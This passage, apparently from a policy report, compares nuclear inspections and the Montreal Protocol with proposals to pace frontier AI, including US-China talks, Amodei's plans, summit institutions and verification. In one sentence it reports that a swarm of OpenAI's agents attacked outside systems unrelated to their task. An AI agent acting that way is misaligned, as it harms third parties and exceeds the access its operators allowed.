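The Soviet Union began to support inspections around 1963. By then both superpowers feared that many more countries would get nuclear weapons, and the Soviets worried about West Germany in particular. In August 1967, the two governments submitted identical drafts of a non-proliferation treaty. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not agreed on who would inspect Western Europe, which had its own inspectors under Euratom, the European nuclear energy community.

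The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. It requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA checks on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Inspections were no longer optional for these countries, and the agency's workload grew as more of them joined. In return, all members promised to share peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate on disarmament. The treaty does not require those five to accept inspections.

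The IAEA pays for most inspections from members' dues, while its technical aid relies on voluntary contributions. In the early 1970s, members also limited what poorer countries paid towards inspections, which removed one reason to oppose them. Inspections now take more than a third of the regular budget. Developing countries have insisted that aid should grow as well, so both have expanded together. The critics' fear therefore doesn't fit the IAEA well, probably partly because donors who wanted more training courses could not take the money from inspections. This protection is incomplete because the agency also uses voluntary contributions for some inspection work.

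Functionalism explains this only a little better. The projects came before the inspections, as the theory predicts, and by 1968 the agency had staff, rules and a reputation that made it an obvious choice for the job. But it had held the power to inspect since 1957 and made little use of it until the superpowers wanted it to. The projects don't seem to have created the demand for inspections, although they kept a suitable organisation in existence.

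A body can also take on a contentious mandate without a long period of projects first. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons began work in 1997 with inspection as its central task, because its founding treaty required it.

Even a hard mandate can be too narrow. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was checking the sites Iraq had declared. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access and more information, but each country decides whether to sign one.

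### How the Montreal Protocol became stricter

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its first version required developed countries to halve their use of five CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. Within five years, governments had tightened the target to an almost complete phase-out by 1996.

Governments can tighten the schedule for a listed chemical without negotiating a new treaty. If they fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, and the change binds even those who voted against it. Under the 1987 text, the majority also had to represent at least half of the members' consumption of the chemicals. In 1990 governments replaced that condition with separate majorities among developing countries and among the others, so neither group could impose a schedule on the other. In practice, they have adopted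 these adjustments by consensus, but an objector knows that the others could vote. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

Trade measures made staying out costly. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from most non-members and later had to stop exporting the chemicals to them. Suppose staying out saves a country 10, and losing all its trade in the affected goods would cost it 25. If members account for 30% of that trade, the country loses 7.5 by staying out, which is less than it saves, so it has no reason to join. If they account for 50%, it loses 12.5 and is better off joining. Once it joins, members account for more of the trade, so other countries have more reason to join too. South Korea, a major exporter of electronics and cars, joined in 1992, probably in part to protect its trade.

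At least every four years, expert panels reassess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology. Many of the technology panel's specialists come from industry. They advise on which uses of a chemical have workable substitutes, and governments then set the deadlines. These reviews gave governments regular occasions to reconsider the rules and made it harder for a company to claim a change was impossible when its competitors' engineers had said otherwise.

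Poorer countries received ten extra years to comply and, from 1991, money from a Multilateral Fund. The fund pays the extra cost of complying, such as replacing equipment in a refrigerator factory. Developed countries pay into it under a formula based on UN dues, and developing countries hold half the seats on its executive committee. It started with $160 million for three years, and donors promised another $80 million if China and India joined, which both soon did.

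A factory conversion is an applied project, like those that other bodies carry out instead of making rules, but the country receiving the money also has a legal deadline to meet. Demonstrations of new equipment can help governments decide how strict the next deadline should be. The pilot phase for joint climate projects had a weaker link between projects and rules, because governments had promised to decide by a fixed date what would follow it.

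The ozone problem was also easier than most. A few companies made the chemicals. DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits in 1986 and could expect to sell substitutes. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in the 1970s, so American firms wanted foreign competitors to face similar limits. If substitutes had been much more expensive, voting rules and a fund might not have been enough.

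Outsiders can also check compliance by measuring the air. In 2018, scientists reported rising emissions of CFC-11, although governments were reporting almost no production. Researchers used measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government took action against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

### Which of these conditions hold for frontier AI?

| Condition | Nuclear inspections | Montreal Protocol | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
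|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal states want a rule | Both superpowers, from the mid-1960s | The United States early, Europe later | The US and China discuss incidents, not joint limits |
| A treaty creates a duty | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reluctant states gain something | Nuclear technology | Money and extra time | Some offers of technology, with no safety duties attached |
| Staying out is costly | Many suppliers require inspections | Trade bans | US chip controls, not tied to a shared rule |
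| Core work has steady funding | Mostly from dues | By formula | UN bodies depend on a shrinking budget and gifts |
| Others can detect cheating | Site visits and records of material | Trade records and air samples | Only to a small extent |

The nuclear comparison is least reassuring when it comes to who would have to accept limits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restrained countries without bombs, and the superpowers that wrote it exempted themselves from inspections. A rule about frontier AI would have to restrain the United States and China. A closer parallel is the treaties in which the superpowers limited their own missiles. Their 1987 treaty let each side's inspectors into the other's bases, but neither had allowed anything similar in the first forty years of the nuclear age.

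Detection is also harder for AI. An inspector can weigh uranium and compare it with the records, and leaked CFCs eventually reach the atmosphere, where they can be measured. Large data centres are fairly easy to find because they need so much electricity and cooling, but from outside, one training a dangerous model looks like one answering customers' questions. A developer can also copy a finished model, which is impossible with plutonium.

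The outlook for outside pressure is better. A small number of companies design and make the most advanced AI chips, so supplier countries could make access conditional on accepting a safety rule. The United States already restricts exports, but it does so for its own strategic advantage, and accepting strict safety rules would not qualify a country for more chips.

The most important condition that frontier AI lacks may be a technical substitute. CFC producers could keep making refrigerants while they switched to other chemicals. AI developers do not yet have a comparably safe way to continue at full speed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Alignment means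 making a model's aims and behaviour match what people intend.

### What the calls to pace AI would require

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors (Fortune, 2026). They said the world lacked the technical and governance tools to pace it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they wanted mechanisms for future coordination and were not asking companies to slow down yet.

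The letter could easily lead to an applied project. A government could fund research on verification, hold workshops and publish a toolkit without agreeing that anyone should ever slow down. The research would still be valuable, since a rule is weak if nobody can check compliance. But supporters would need to get a date set for deciding what to do with the results, or they could end up like the supporters of the health research treaty.

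Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI leaders increasingly think a slowdown may be necessary. They argue for coordination because a lab that slowed down alone would risk falling behind its competitors.

In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems unrelated to their task. Companies would first admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts with access similar to an employee's, who would check safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democracies would then coordinate on standards and limits, with help from governments where the law prevented this. The last step would be to coordinate with authoritarian governments,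 as far as compliance could be verified. Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in that order.

In November, Amodei turned part of this into an outline for American legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The outline calls for risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and controls on the overall pace of AI development. Under it, the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

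An American law would leave Chinese developers free to continue. If American developers are 180 days ahead and have to wait 60 to 90 days with each new generation while Chinese developers do not, their lead would disappear after two or three generations. Amodei wants to preserve that lead, so his plan eventually depends on reaching an agreement with China or keeping advanced chips from China.

An international forum that took up the idea would have to decide at least four things:

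- how strong a model must be before the wait applies
- what evidence would allow a developer to continue
- who would examine that evidence, and how much they could tell other governments
- what would happen to a company or country that did not wait

Each choice would create commercial winners and losers. A threshold based on computing power would be easy to state, but a developer with better methods could stay below it. One based on dangerous abilities would be closer to the real concern, but governments would need common tests, and they have not returned to the thresholds that ministers discussed at Seoul. The condition for ending the wait matters more than its length. If a developer only had to wait 90 days, it could then release a model with serious problems still unsolved.

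Governments could handle rapid change with a process modelled on the Montreal Protocol. They would agree on the structure in a treaty, let an expert panel review the thresholds every few months, and allow a qualified majority to adjust them. The majority would have to include both the United States and China, since neither would otherwise accept the arrangement. Each could then veto both stricter and weaker rules, so the starting thresholds would be very important.

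### Two summit tracks and a permanent secretariat

In *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Oxford Martin School, 2026), Velasco, Schuler and colleagues observe that the series has grown and has hosts lined up through 2028, but still depends on informal arrangements, an improvised secretariat and the host's preferred agenda. They recommend a more settled structure, with two tracks of participation, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agenda planning and separate technical meetings. Yoshua Bengio contributed to the paper.

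The two-track idea comes from an earlier Oxford memo. In RUSI's summary, one track would continue the Bletchley summit's work on governing frontier AI, while the other would bring more participants together to discuss how advanced AI can serve the public. Campos and Touzet suggest creating a new forum if this fails.

When the Seoul ministers' plan for risk thresholds lapsed at Paris, no permanent staff were responsible for raising the subject again. Under this proposal, a secretariat could circulate a draft before each summit and make governments explain why they were dropping it. Separate technical meetings would also give specialists time to work on tests without competing with investment announcements.

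Legitimacy is the main difficulty. The frontier track would presumably consist mostly of countries with leading developers or strong testing institutes. Governments outside it, whose people would face the same risks, might reasonably see it as a club that makes decisions for them. The organisers could respond by giving the wider track the right to question the smaller one, reserving seats for countries without frontier developers, and publishing the technical evidence. The Montreal fund's committee shows that such an arrangement can work. However, its developing members had bargaining power because the protocol depended on them to stop using CFCs, and most countries have less to withhold in AI.

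A secretariat also could not overcome a pivotal state's refusal. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* cites a Times report that the United States insisted that the Paris statement leave out existential risk, the environmental effects of AI and the United Nations. If the report is accurate, American officials objected to the subject of the frontier track as well as to global institutions.

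### Could a few pivotal states start?

The United States and China have gone further with each other than in any global forum. In September 2026, the White House announced a channel with China for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese government statement with almost the same terms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides also expected to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. But when Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on the channel, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Straits Times report.

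EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Agreeing on a threshold for alerts would be a useful first step, because the two governments would have to define a serious incident together but would not have to limit any model.

This step-by-step approach resembles functionalism. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, made a similar case about the wider US-China relationship when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. He said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that starting with something easy could "build more mutual trust" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

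Whether trust would be enough depends on what each side wants. Suppose, as an invented example, that two countries choose whether to race or slow down. Each gets 3 if both slow down, 2 if both race, and 1 if it slows down alone. If racing alone brings 4, a country does better by racing whether it expects the other to slow down (4 instead of 3) or to race (2 instead of 1), so no amount of trust would make slowing down the better choice.

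Now suppose both countries come to believe that racing alone is dangerous even for the winner, so that it brings only 2.5. A country then does better to slow down if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Contact between scientists, joint tests and an incident channel could make each country more confident that the other will slow down. Scientific assessment could matter even more, because it can change how much each side thinks winning is worth.

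If racing alone really is worth 4, the countries need checks and penalties. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed 2 to deter cheating. Better verification would reduce the penalty needed.

American opposition to binding international rules is the obvious obstacle, but it may not be permanent. The Soviet Union also opposed nuclear inspections until it saw them as a way to restrain others, and Washington now accepts talks on AI risks with its main rival, though not UN authority. Its position could change again after a serious incident. But inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly restrained third countries, so Moscow gave up much less by accepting them than Washington would by accepting a limit on frontier AI.

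Small groups can also prepare rules for others to join. Brookings argues that such groups work faster and avoid gridlock or weak texts. It traces the OECD's AI principles, and later the G20's, to G7 meetings in 2016 and 2017. Those principles were easy to adopt because they bind nobody. The non-proliferation treaty is a better precedent because it is binding. Two governments wrote the first common draft, and others won stronger promises on technology and disarmament before they signed.

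### Who would pay, and who would be in charge?

A forum on frontier AI could copy the IAEA's separate budgets, using dues for assessment and verification and voluntary contributions for training. The $5 million to $7 million a year that Brookings considers the minimum might cover a secretariat and expert meetings. It wouldn't cover an inspectorate, since nuclear inspections cost well over €100 million a year. Brookings also warns that governments must either take money from existing work or accept it from rich countries and large technology companies, which will attach conditions.

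Company money would add to fears of capture, in which the industry controls the rules it is supposed to follow. A rule that makes every company wait, for example, can protect whichever one is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf responded to Amodei's September essay by asking whether the AI industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

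The White House has already tried a form of industry self-policing. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, but leaves possible laws for later. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

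A company's profit from a rule is not enough reason to reject it. DuPont had a commercial interest in limits on CFCs, and the limits still protected the ozone layer. Governments chose the deadlines, and scientists outside the industry could measure the results. Anthropic doesn't seem to have comparable influence over Washington. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic, although Karpf notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had welcomed the September plan.

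The independence of AI evaluators could be a practical test of whether a plan resists capture. Amodei compares these evaluators to bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. Many banking regulators get their funding from fees that banks must pay by law, but the banks can't choose their supervisors or stop paying after a critical report. Governments could fund AI evaluators the same way. Under a voluntary arrangement, a company can end the evaluators' access when it becomes inconvenient.

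### Access in exchange for obligations

Both the nuclear treaty and the ozone protocol gave countries something in return for accepting a rule. An AI forum could offer computing power, models and training to governments that agreed to test systems, report incidents and prevent unsupervised training of frontier models on their territory. Capacity-building is the subject developing countries most want to discuss, and tying it to obligations, as the Montreal fund did, would give them a reason to accept those obligations.

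The United States is making such a bargain harder. It offers financing and technical help to countries that adopt American AI without requiring them to join an international safety regime. Nuclear suppliers similarly undercut the IAEA in the 1950s by selling directly to customers. A government that can get the technology from Washington or Beijing without conditions has little reason to accept a forum's conditions. Suppliers would first have to agree among themselves, as the main nuclear exporters began to do in the 1970s after India tested a device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor.

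China needs a different bargain because it has its own frontier developers. Advanced chips are the most obvious thing to offer, but CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American restrictions on AI chips among the strains on relations after the Shenzhen meeting. Amodei also wants to keep export controls while seeking coordination on safety. That is consistent if the aim is to slow China while negotiating, but it rules out the most valuable concession. Each side would have to accept a delay in exchange for the other doing the same.

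The strongest objection to either bargain is that compliance would be hard to verify. Once a country has chips or a copy of a model, outsiders may not know how it uses them, and inspectors could carry away commercial or military secrets. Suppliers could keep the model on their own computers, give countries without frontier developers access over a network, and withdraw that access after a violation. Those countries would then depend on a foreign supplier, and some would refuse for that reason.

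The most promising precedent for the United States and China may be the compromise the IAEA reached with Euratom in the 1970s. The European inspectors kept their role, and the IAEA checked their findings with its own measurements and visits. Each country could similarly place its own evaluators inside its companies, then let a small international team repeat some of their tests on a protected copy of the model. Governments would still have to trust that the copy matched the real model and that no other model was hidden elsewhere. Verifying the copy looks like a solvable technical problem, and research of the kind the employees requested could help. Finding a hidden model would require inspections of data centres, which neither government has offered.
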